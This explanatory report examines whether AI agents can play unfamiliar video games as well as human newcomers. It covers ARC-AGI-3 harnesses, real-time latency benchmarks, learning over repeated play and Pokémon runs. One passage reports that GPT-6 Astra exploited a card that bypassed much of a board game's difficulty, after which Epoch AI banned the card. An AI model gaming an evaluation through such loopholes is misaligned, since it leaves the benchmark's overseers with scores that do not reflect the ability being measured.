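| Images in place of numbers | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Every frame stored, with a tool for viewing any part of it | 94.10 |
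| A tool for reading exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Images may help less than the first jump suggests. The official 13.33 came through OpenAI's API, while the researchers ran all the later set-ups through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also found that the finished harness worked about as well with grids of numbers as with images.

They suspect that images helped at first because they take up less of the context window. A frame takes about 4,000 tokens as numbers but only 308 as an image. If every action produces seven frames, a window of 175,000 tokens fills up after about six actions with numbers and about eighty with images.

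Storing the frames brought the largest gain among the directly comparable set-ups. The model normally receives only the final frame after each action, but storage lets it retrieve any earlier frame and enlarge any part of it. After the board reset in one game, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns and used them to reconstruct the map. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the features were added. Notes added only about four points, but they might have added more if the model had not already had a continuous conversation.

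The model uses one file for lasting knowledge about the game and another as a scratchpad for the current level. Before each action, it is prompted to predict what it will see, and afterwards to describe what changed. This setup is not specific to one game.

The three runs had similar scores of 99.00, 98.90 and 99.23. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol lost points in only one game, where it took 1,135 actions against a human baseline of 776. Claude Opus 5 scored a perfect 100 in the same harness, compared with 40.68 in the official one, and used 57.4% fewer actions than the human baseline. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored only 66.93, so the result also depends on the model.

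The researchers also showed the same games to GPT-5.6 Sol in 3D. Its score fell to 84.12, and it needed 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. The rules had not changed, so it did worse because the picture was harder to read. Most commercial 3D games are much more cluttered than these.

### The same harness on other games

*VISTA* needed little adaptation for *GameWorld* and AI GameStore. On *GameWorld*, the model received the task, the controls and screenshots, and played with an ordinary keyboard and mouse.

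| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, three runs | People |
|---|---|---|
| *GameWorld*, tasks completed | 64.7%, 64.7%, 60.6% | Novice 55.3%, expert 77.1% |
| AI GameStore, ten public games | 120, 149, 140 | Median 100 |

When *GameWorld* gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, the model's average rises from 63.3% to 79.3%, so it got a little under halfway, on average, through the tasks it failed. The AI GameStore totals are geometric means, which can hide low scores on individual games.

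The model still has trouble with some visual tasks. On 39 picture puzzles that involve following a path through a maze or tracing tangled lines, the viewing tools raised its accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%, while people get about 92% right. A player who cannot reliably follow a line would also struggle to read a winding road on a map or a crowded network of pipes in a factory game.

The researchers cannot rule out that the public games were in the models' training data, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both came out after the games. They suggest testing the harness on private games. Memorisation alone cannot explain the score's rise from 47 to 99, because the model was the same throughout. But it could have raised the final scores, which are the ones that matter in a comparison with people.

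### Writing the rules as a program

Several other harnesses reached near-perfect scores on the public games by having the model write a small copy of each game. The model can then try moves in the copy without using up actions in the real game.

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, ask for a Python program with four functions:

- The first builds a starting state from the opening picture of a level.
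- The second works out how an action changes that state.
- The third draws the screen that should result.
- The fourth decides whether the level is won, lost or still going.

For the game with the container and the paint, the state might include the container's position and the colour of paint it holds. The harness replays the recorded actions in the program and compares the predicted screens with the real ones. If they differ, the model can correct the program. If they match, a planner searches for a series of actions that wins the level in the program. The model then plays those actions in the real game one at a time and checks the screen after each.

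A program that matches past screens may still be wrong about moves nobody has tried, or about the goal. Lehmann and colleagues tested several ways of using such programs with Claude Opus 4.8. When the harness automatically repaired the programs after every failed check, they became much more accurate, but the agent scored only 83.07. When the playing agent decided when to ask a second agent for a program, it scored 88.49. The researchers ran each version only once, so the gap could partly be luck. With stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the second version scored 100.

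Schema, the harness Zeng and colleagues published in July, works in a similar way. It keeps a complete record of play, tests the model's program against all of it, and cancels planned actions as soon as a prediction fails. Its best score, 98.98, also benefited from second attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game first, Claude Fable 5 replayed the games where Opus scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the better result for each game. Lehmann and colleagues point out that this rule can never lower a score. The rule would be unfair in Alexander's comparison, where no other player can replace the newcomer after a bad first session.

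The best models no longer seem to need such programs for these games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared an agent that had to maintain and check a program with one that only had to describe the game in words, though both could run short scripts. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with only the written description, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent with a checked program scored higher and also succeeded at a lower reasoning setting.

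In an update, Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Every version, including the one with no program, averaged at least 98.68. GPT-6.2 Sol played all 25 games perfectly for about $31. Less than four months earlier, Opus 5 had cost $2,986.

Copying a game's rules works well when the game is small, turn-based and free of chance. *VISTA* predicts that this will become harder as games become more visually complex, and its harness avoids it. A flight simulator, for example, would probably be too complex to reconstruct quickly from screenshots. A model could still write a program for one part of a commercial game, such as one that calculates how many farms it needs to feed a given army.

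### The dispute over OpenAI's settings

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games using ARC Prize's official harness. OpenAI found this odd because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics, so the company looked at how the harness worked.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work the game out again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

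OpenAI switched on two features it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other compacted older context instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with Anthropic's 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private games. Opus 5 had scored 40.68% on the public games in the official harness, so GPT-5.6 Sol was still slightly behind.

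In reply, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer could use. According to The Decoder, he acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

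In September, ARC Prize added Provider Adapter results, which use the developer's memory features to let a model keep its earlier reasoning. With these features, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at the highest one, so keeping earlier reasoning helped more than increasing the reasoning effort on each move.

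The score with the developer's features is more relevant to Alexander's question. He asks whether an AI can play the games, so there is no reason to switch off memory that every customer gets. Human newcomers also remember their plans from one click to the next.

### What programmers may do in a few days

Chollet's distinction needs some adjustment for the market, because Alexander expects programmers to do some work for each game. A harness for a flight simulator, for example, has to specify which key moves the rudder. The sensible rule is to let programmers help the model operate the game but not play it well. They may capture the window, list the controls and restart the game after a crash, but they should not write a landing procedure into the prompt unless the newcomer gets the same one.

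Developers probably need more than a few days to build a good general harness. But if they finish it before the games are selected, it is reasonable to treat it as part of the AI, like the AI's training. The time limit would then apply only to adapting the harness to each game, which could be quick if it uses the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI points to a video by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, beats a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is a fairly easy case, because the game is turn-based and a sequel to a well-known one.

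Developers may disagree about whether a harness is general. After Symbolica released one for ARC-AGI-3, the Hacker News user lairv, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, relayed its developers' view that it was not specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Such disagreements matter less when games are drawn at random, because nobody knows in advance which games to write tips for.

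Practice is harder to prevent in the days after the draw. A programmer or another AI could play the game and put what they learned in the tested AI's notes. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, a software company's account of its own tests, reports that a Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6's earlier play. Gemini's weights were the same both times, but the notes let it benefit from another model's practice. The AI in Alexander's test should therefore start with empty notes.

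Programmers also have to run the game to check that the connection works. They can do most of this checking with scripted key presses. If they need to run the model as well, they should delete everything it wrote before the test begins.

An AI may instead improve its own harness during the test. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, the software started with no hand-crafted tools. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, ARC Prize saw it write a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of guards. ARC Prize counts such a result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

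Alexander's wording probably allows this, since the programmers add nothing after the start. It might even allow an aimbot that the AI writes during its first match, using only what it can see on the screen, though the AI would have to write the program while other players were shooting at it.

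## Playing in real time

A shooter or flight simulator keeps running while the AI decides what to do. Most results so far come from turn-based games or from games paused while the AI decides. In two recent tests that ran the same games both paused and in real time, a leading harness had between a third and a half fewer successes in real time.

### What the delay costs

The harness captures the screen and sends it to the model, often on a distant server. The model computes a reply, and the harness presses the chosen key. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed these steps in browser games. Capturing a frame took about 0.14 seconds and starting the next key press another 0.06, while a typical call to GPT-6.1 Sol took 6.1 seconds. Running many games at once can add to the delay. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) describes a set-up in which every screenshot and action passes through a central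 server.

A model that needs five seconds per decision can take only twelve actions a minute. In a game running at 60 frames a second, it misses 300 frames per decision, while a person reacts within roughly 15 to 20 frames. An enemy running at five metres a second covers 25 metres before the model shoots, so the model fires at an empty spot.

Even a short delay can lose a game. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which a left turn was safe when the model saw the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to choose the turn, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake was one square further down when it turned, and the turn took it into a trap.

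### How fast current models are

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the response times of 12 models on live games and web tasks. Pan and colleagues timed several smaller models. The table shows a selection of these times.

| Model | Seconds per decision | Frames missed at 60 per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium reasoning effort | 19.0 | 1,138 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low effort | 5.5 | 329 |
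| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 3.3 | 200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 2.7 | 163 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, low effort | 1.6 | 97 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 1.1 | 68 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.47 | 28 |
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 | 15 |

The last three are decision models, which pick from a list of possible actions instead of writing out an answer. The first and last figures come from Pan and colleagues, who gave the models text descriptions of the game, so those two figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

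A trader on Manifold estimated that a shooter requires responses within about 300 milliseconds. At the time, models took tens of seconds to choose a move in Pokémon, which the trader considered about 100 times too slow. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra is now about eleven times too slow. The fastest decision models are fast enough, but they don't play very well.

### GameWorld

Each of the 170 browser-game tasks in *GameWorld* has an instruction and a numerical target. The software reads the result from the game's internal variables, so no judge has to interpret the screen. In the standard version, the game pauses while the model thinks. After a fatal mistake the game restarts, but the actions already taken still count towards the limit of 100.

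The original test, published in April, covered 13 models. Some sent raw clicks and key presses, others chose named commands such as "jump", and five did both. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came first, completing 21.2% of tasks, and the weakest models completed 12.4%. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the top model and the two human players.

| Genre | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Novice | Expert |
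|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 5.7 | 45.7 | 65.7 |
| Platformer | 25.0 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
| Puzzle | 25.7 | 51.4 | 68.6 |
| Runner | 32.5 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Simulation | 10.0 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
| All | 21.2 | 55.3 | 77.1 |

Slow responses can't explain these gaps, because the game paused while the models responded. The models did especially badly at simple timing games, such as Breakout and a game about stacking moving blocks, where they acted at the wrong moment even with unlimited time to decide. By October, though, GPT-5.6 Sol in the *VISTA* harness had overtaken the novice in paused play.

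GameWorld also has a live version, GameWorld-RT, but its first results don't show how much time pressure lowers scores. The developers tested only two Qwen models. The larger one took 6.2 seconds per step and completed 17.1% of tasks, and the smaller took 2.4 seconds and completed 15.6%. Both scores are about three points higher than the same models' averages in paused play. The developers warn against this comparison because a live game keeps running while the model chooses its next action, so 100 actions cover more playing time.

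In *VISTA*, Zhao and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the 170 tasks. It completed 84.1% of them when the game paused for the model and 42.9% when the game kept running. These runs allowed 100 model calls and 2,000 seconds of game time per task, so neither figure should be compared with the novice's 55.3%.

### The same games on two clocks

Zhao and colleagues also built AFK-Bench, named after gamers' shorthand for "away from keyboard". It has 120 browser games, sorted by what happens to a player who does nothing for a minute. In 40 "hostile" games, such as shooters, that player gets hurt or loses. In 40 "benign" games, such as some racing games, the game continues but the player loses only time. The other 40 are turn-based.

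AutoPILOT's developers compared their harness, which lets the model write programs that play the game, with *VISTA*, which sends at most one action per model call. Both used GPT-6.1 Sol. The figures are percentages of sessions won.

| Games | *VISTA*, paused | *VISTA*, live | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 56.7 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| Benign | 55.8 | 37.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
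| Turn-based | 55.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| All | 56.1 | 38.3 | 73.1 | 68.6 |

*VISTA* did equally well in all three groups with the clock stopped. When the clock ran, it lost 40 points in the hostile games and none in the turn-based ones, so the speed of the hostile games caused the drop, not difficulty understanding them. *VISTA*'s tools for looking at old frames didn't help either, and a plain version of Codex without them won 38.9% of live sessions.

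In *Realtime-Bench*, which has 20 games and 30 web tasks, the drop was even steeper. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both at high reasoning effort, each completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, but only 14% and 24%, respectively, in real time. Higher reasoning effort improved the scores of all six models tested when the clock was paused, but often lowered them in real time. GPT-5.6 Sol's real-time score fell from 16% at low effort to 8% at high effort.

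Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people through Prolific to play live. These players succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, and the best AI in 31.7%. The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AIs took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

This is the most direct evidence that people still win when nobody stops the clock, but it probably exaggerates their lead over the best available systems. Many of the games were versions of familiar ones, such as Snake and Tetris, so some participants were hardly beginners. The AIs received only one picture per second and had to choose each action separately. (On the web tasks, which came with long and unfamiliar rules, GPT-6 Astra beat the people by 52.2% to 7.3%.)

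The AIs sometimes failed even when they had noticed a danger in time. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a hole ahead and clear road to its right, but it decided to wait for a second and crashed.

### Small networks that act many times a second

One way to play in real time is to train a network small enough to keep up with the game. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did this in StarCraft II and Dota 2, but only after enormous amounts of practice at those games. NitroGen is a more general attempt, though it cannot plan far ahead.

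Lumine, a vision-language model trained for open-world 3D games, is designed to keep some reasoning during real-time play. According to Zhao and colleagues, it reads five frames a second, issues actions 30 times a second, and stops to reason only when necessary. Its developers had to train it for this kind of play, whereas Alexander allows programmers only days.

Decision models avoid the special training. Pan and colleagues tested ten of them on simple games, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris. Each model read a text description of the game and chose from the legal actions. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is a fixed target such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

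When the games paused for the models to respond, GPT-6.1 Sol beat the decision model Jev in five of the six types of game. In real time, Jev averaged 13.51 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.51, because Jev answered in half a second and GPT-6.1 Sol took 19 seconds. Still, 13.51 is a poor score, and no model scored above 16.62. JevK5 4B, which reacts about as fast as a person, scored 7.42.

### A slow model directing a fast one

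Developers can also have a slow model plan while a fast one acts. In AsyncLLM, which Zhao and colleagues describe, a background process sets the strategy in Doom while a faster one picks the action for each frame. SIMA 2 can similarly take instructions from a larger Gemini model.

Nobody has shown that such pairs can play a wide variety of games. AgileThinker, which runs a planner and a quick responder side by side, has played three grid games. DPT-Agent, in which a model writes rules for a fast program to follow, has played only the cooking game Overcooked. Both read the game state as text.

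Pan and colleagues had the slow model teach Jev between games instead. After Jev played, GPT-6.1 Sol studied its failures, went back to saved moments and tried other moves with the game paused. It then wrote short instructions for Jev, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. The researchers kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score on the final test had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and it had improved at all six types of game.

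This counts as practice under the market's question, because the teacher worked on the same six types of game that Jev then faced. It could also rewind the games, which a newcomer can't do.

### A model that writes its own player

AutoPILOT lets the model send a single action, a fixed list of actions, or a short Python program that watches the screen and keeps playing for up to two minutes. The program returns control to the model when it finishes, when it runs into something it wasn't written for, or when the screen changes completely. The model then looks at the result and can write a better program.

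In the space shooter Praxis Fighter X, GPT-6.1 Sol quickly lost three times. It then wrote a program that finds the ship by its blue hull and the bullets by their bright red and magenta colors, and steers the ship away from the bullets while firing. The program won the game 86 seconds after the start of the session.

Each step of such a program takes about 0.4 seconds, or 25 frames. That is a bit slower than human reactions but about fifteen times faster than calling the model. On *GameWorld*, AutoPILOT lost only 2.9 points when the game ran in real time, falling to 80.0%. Its live sessions on AFK-Bench cost $0.89, compared with $1.50 for *VISTA*'s, because it called the model less often.

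Weaker models benefited too. Hy4-flash, an open model, won 3.3% of live sessions in *VISTA* and 32.5% in AutoPILOT. AutoPILOT with GPT-6 Astra won 70% of the hostile games.

Still, these results make the method look better than it is. AFK-Bench includes only games that a prewritten script was shown to win in real time, so the selection favours games that programs can play. The graphics are also simple. Finding a blue ship by its colour is much easier than finding a soldier in a dark 3D corridor.

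We should also be cautious because, oddly, the programs won almost as many games when they couldn't read the screen. When Zhao and colleagues limited the programs to pressing keys at planned times, the programs still won 78 of the 120 games, compared with 83 for the full version. Much of the gain therefore comes from well-timed sequences rather than quick reactions. Blind sequences would be much less useful against human opponents, who don't repeat themselves.

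### Is that playing without practice?

Traders on Manifold argued about this before AutoPILOT existed. One suggested that a language model could write a simple bot for a shooter and improve it in the background. Another objected that the AI gets no chance to practise, and that writing a bot that plays from screen captures is "anything but simple". AutoPILOT has since weakened the second objection, at least for browser games.

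Whether the first objection holds depends on when the AI writes the program. If the clock keeps running while it writes, as with an aimbot written during its first match, the AI is still playing. A person who works out a firing rhythm and repeats it without thinking is doing something similar. The trader's fallback, a standard shooter bot that the AI brings along and adjusts, seems acceptable on the same terms as a general harness.

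The failed attempts count as playing time, and AutoPILOT needs many of them. Without a restart, it won only 11.7% of the hostile sessions, barely more than *VISTA*'s 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, it won 54.2%, while *VISTA* won only 15.8%.

This might be human level, since newcomers also lose their first games of a hard shooter. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test human players, so we don't know whether a newcomer would win 10% of these first attempts or 60%.

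### Musk's League of Legends challenge

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a much harder test, in which Grok 5, an upcoming model from his company xAI, would play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Grok would see the monitor through a camera, no more sharply than a person with normal eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a human.

No such match appears to have taken place by early December 2026. In September, *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) still discussed Grok 4.7, and Musk was promising that Grok would *make* photorealistic games.

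A Grok victory would not have answered Alexander's question, since Musk's conditions didn't forbid practice and League of Legends is a single, well-known game. But Musk's limits would be a sensible addition to the market's rules. Without a limit on speed, a bot that the AI writes during its first match could win by aiming faster than any human can.

### Must the AI keep up with the clock?

Several traders assume that the AI has to play in real time. One on Manifold thought a YES was unlikely because of real-time 3D games, unless the harness could include an aimbot. The criteria partly support this assumption, because two of Alexander's three examples, shooters and flight simulators, normally run in real time.

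Other traders rely on the 50% rule. On their reading, the AI could fail at every shooter and still pass by doing well at enough of the slower games. One expected games that need fast reactions to be much trickier, but still thought "over 50%" was very doable within two years.

How well that works depends on the share of fast games in the draw. Call it r, and suppose the AI matches newcomers in a share s of the slow games and f of the fast ones. It passes if

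(1 − r)s + rf > 0.5.

With s at 85% and f at 10%, the AI passes as long as fast games make up less than about 47% of the draw. If f rises to 40%, the limit is about 78%. Action games alone make up about a third of Steam's catalogue and over half of the revenue from its bigger sellers, and racing games and many simulators are fast as well. An AI that is very poor at fast games might therefore narrowly pass with an unweighted draw, but it would fail with one weighted by revenue.

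The two readings are compatible. The fairest rule is probably to run each game as it would run for the newcomer, and to count the AI's defeats in fast games towards the just under half of games that it may fail. The AI could then pause wherever human players can, as in many single-player strategy games and flight simulators. AFK-Bench blocked the pause buttons. Pausing would help a slow model a great deal in two of Alexander's three genres, but not in an online shooter.

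## Learning during hours of play

An AI can play as well as a newcomer does in their first session and still fail the market's test, because Alexander also requires it to improve. It may take up to ten times as long as the newcomer, but whether it passes depends on how testers measure the time and how long they run the comparison.

### Three clocks

Testers could count hours of play (game time), hours on the wall clock, or the amount of computation. Suppose a person needs two hours to learn to beat the easiest opponent in the unfamiliar strategy game, so the AI is allowed 20. The AI could stay within that limit by one of the first two measures and exceed it by the other.

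| How the AI learns to win | Game time | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|
| One copy plays for 15 hours without pausing | 15 hours: passes | 15 hours: passes |
| Sixty copies play for one hour and pool their notes | 60 hours: fails | 1 hour: passes |
| One copy plays for 5 hours and pauses for 45 hours to think | 5 hours: passes | 50 hours: fails |

Alexander probably meant game time. In a turn-based game, testers can count actions instead. ARC Prize does this to measure how much experience an AI needed, since the cost of computing shows only what resources it used.

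It is also better to compare how long each player takes to reach the same level than how steeply their scores rise. An AI that starts well has less left to learn, so its flatter curve shouldn't count against it.

The length of the test matters because an AI may learn quickly and then stop improving. For example, a person's score in the strategy game might rise steadily from 10 to 50 over 20 hours, while the AI's score climbs from 10 to 30 in two hours and stays there. The AI reaches 30 five times as fast as the person, so it would pass a two-hour test, but it would probably fail a 20-hour test.

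### Atari, from 38 days to two hours

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program trained on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or 38 days without a break. The professional tester it was compared with had practised for two hours. The program played about 460 times as long, far more than Alexander allows.

Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2019, gives a program about as much practice as the tester had. In each of 26 games it may take 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so the total is

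100,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 6,700 seconds,

or a little under two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero reached a median of 109% of the human reference under these conditions. It learned to predict what would follow each action and used the predictions to plan, which let it get more out of every minute of play.

Years before the current models appeared, AI could learn simple games in about as little game time as people need. But the benchmark's designers had picked games that existing programs could already solve with enough practice, and EfficientZero had to learn each one from scratch.

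### Why a language model can stall

EfficientZero's weights changed as it played. A language model's weights usually don't, so whatever it learns during a session has to fit in its context window or its notes. One trader on Manifold thought that such a model might learn as fast as a person for an hour or so, until the context window filled up, and then stop improving when a person wouldn't. Another replied that the AI could get around this by saving memories and looking them up later, or through progress in online learning, where the weights keep changing during use.

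How much saved memories help depends on what the model writes in them. In a test on a Pokémon game, a small open model wrote "All movement directions fail" and then followed that note rather than what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns. A person can also form a wrong belief, but is unlikely to stand still for that long because of it.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests note-taking over tens of hours of play. It uses a text version of an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. An AI plays the opening part of the campaign ten times. Only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to explore. The AI has to discover what the 21 objectives are. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

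An early test, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), found little sign that models improved over repeated play. An outside audit that month found contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in the models' notes.

By October this had changed. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on average than the median human in Epoch AI's study, who also had up to ten playthroughs. The human players came from the researchers' own networks and some already knew the game, so they were probably better than typical newcomers.

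Astra also found a card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. According to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises his reports, Astra exploited the card to get a perfect score in over half of its attempts. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. For Alexander's question, finding such a trick would count as legitimate play.

More memory and more practice don't always help. Epoch AI found that when the software summarised a model's history earlier, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. Epoch also tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra playthroughs had little effect. That looks like the wall the trader described, though Epoch had not yet tested Opus 5.5.

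### Learn2Play Bench

In October 2026, Li, Qiu and colleagues published *Learn2Play Bench*, a broader test of learning from experience. They wrote 20 text games with rules that a model can't know from training, including some that contradict common sense. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Players receive a goal, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and they have to work out the rest.

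An episode is one complete attempt at a game. Players get five episodes of each of the 15 ordinary games and ten of each of the five hardest. The AIs did this three times, with no memory of their earlier trials. Li and colleagues converted every score to a percentage of the best known or estimated result, and gave the five hardest games half the total weight.

They also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. The students couldn't use AI tools or write code, and the highest scorers earned a bonus.

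In the table, "best" is the highest score a player reached in a game, averaged over the games. "Gain" is the difference in score between the first few and last few episodes, and "slope" is the average rise per episode.

| Player | Best | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | 6.59 |
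| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | 5.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | 3.71 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human players scored higher than any AI. But the first row shows the best score among 21 to 30 people in each game, and no one person played that well in every game. The average student is much closer to Alexander's amateur, and every set-up except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode had a best score above the student average.

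The leading models also improved faster than the students. Opus 5 in Claude Code gained 6.59 points per episode, more than twice the average student's 2.72, so it did not need the tenfold allowance.

This lead is probably somewhat exaggerated. The way Li and colleagues handled the human records suggests that some students finished only one episode, which left them no chance to improve. The agents could also write programs to work out hidden rules, which helped them in a game about predicting a machine's output. Five or ten short episodes of a text game are also weak evidence of how agents would perform in the thirtieth hour of a commercial game.

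Gains varied widely between harnesses. Opus 5's scores fell by 5.1 points over the course of play when it kept no record of earlier episodes, so the gains in the other harnesses seem to come from experience. Its scores rose by 11.4 points when the prompt included the complete record of past episodes, by 21.3 with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and by 27.1 with Claude Code. These coding agents let the model decide when to look back, calculate something or check a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol improved just as sharply when it moved from OpenCode to OpenAI's Codex.

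Turning experience into general rules sometimes did harm. In a game about combining gems, one Opus 5 agent tried combining valuable gems once and failed. A program that rewrote the agent's instructions between episodes then added a rule against ever trying that kind of combination. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. The best way to store experience seems to depend on the model. With Kimi K3, a Chinese model, keeping the full record of experience worked better overall than any method that condensed it, but with Opus 5, two of the condensing methods reached higher scores than the full record did.

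The agents also repeated themselves more than people did. After a worse episode, the top three students in each game set a new personal record in the next one 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5 (52 of 238). The human sample is small and includes only the best players, but the difference fits with the agents' tendency to settle for a strategy that partly works.

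### Learning a rule or memorising a level

Strategy games often have a new map each time, so a player has to learn rules that carry over. In ten of the Learn2Play games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues also ran these games without the changes and compared the slopes over ten episodes.

| Agent | Slope, same situation each time | Slope, new situation each time |
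|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Opus 5 kept most of its speed, while Sonnet 5 lost more than half. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested every boss's preferences again. GPT-5 Mini did worse in a game about choosing food for a king. In three of five episodes it always served the first dish on the menu, even though the menu had changed and the king had rejected dishes in that position before.

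Even the larger losses are only about a factor of two, which would use up a small part of the tenfold allowance if the agent initially learned about as fast as a person. Li and colleagues made this comparison only for AIs, so it is unclear how much a new situation slows people down.

### Pokémon

In a Pokémon game, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of monsters and defeats eight gym leaders. The battles are turn-based, which suits slow models. A person typically needs about 25 hours to finish a game.

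Claude models have taken several attempts to finish a Pokémon game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reports that at 48,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 had been stuck in an office building for some time. That model later won all eight badges. Claude Opus 4.7 finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra's blog, reports that this took about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable finished the remake, FireRed, in about 50 hours in June.

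The step counts are hard to compare. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out that Opus 4.7 could queue longer series of button presses in one step than earlier models. Hours are also hard to compare, because they depend on the harness and the speed of the company's servers. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro in about 424, but they used different harnesses.

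Measured in real time, Fable's 50 hours is about twice what a human usually takes, which is well within Alexander's allowance. Fable also had little help, since Anthropic says the harness showed it only screenshots, without maps or navigation tools.

Anthropic published few details about its vision-only Pokémon run, so the blogger Qingze Hu built a similar harness and let Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of FireRed (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, 2026). Each turn, the model received a screenshot and its own notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

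The full run of 2,000 turns lasted six and three-quarter hours. Hu reports that the game never paused, but also that its internal clock advanced by only 19 minutes. These claims can hardly both be true, so we can't tell from the run how much game time Fable needed.

### How much the guides help

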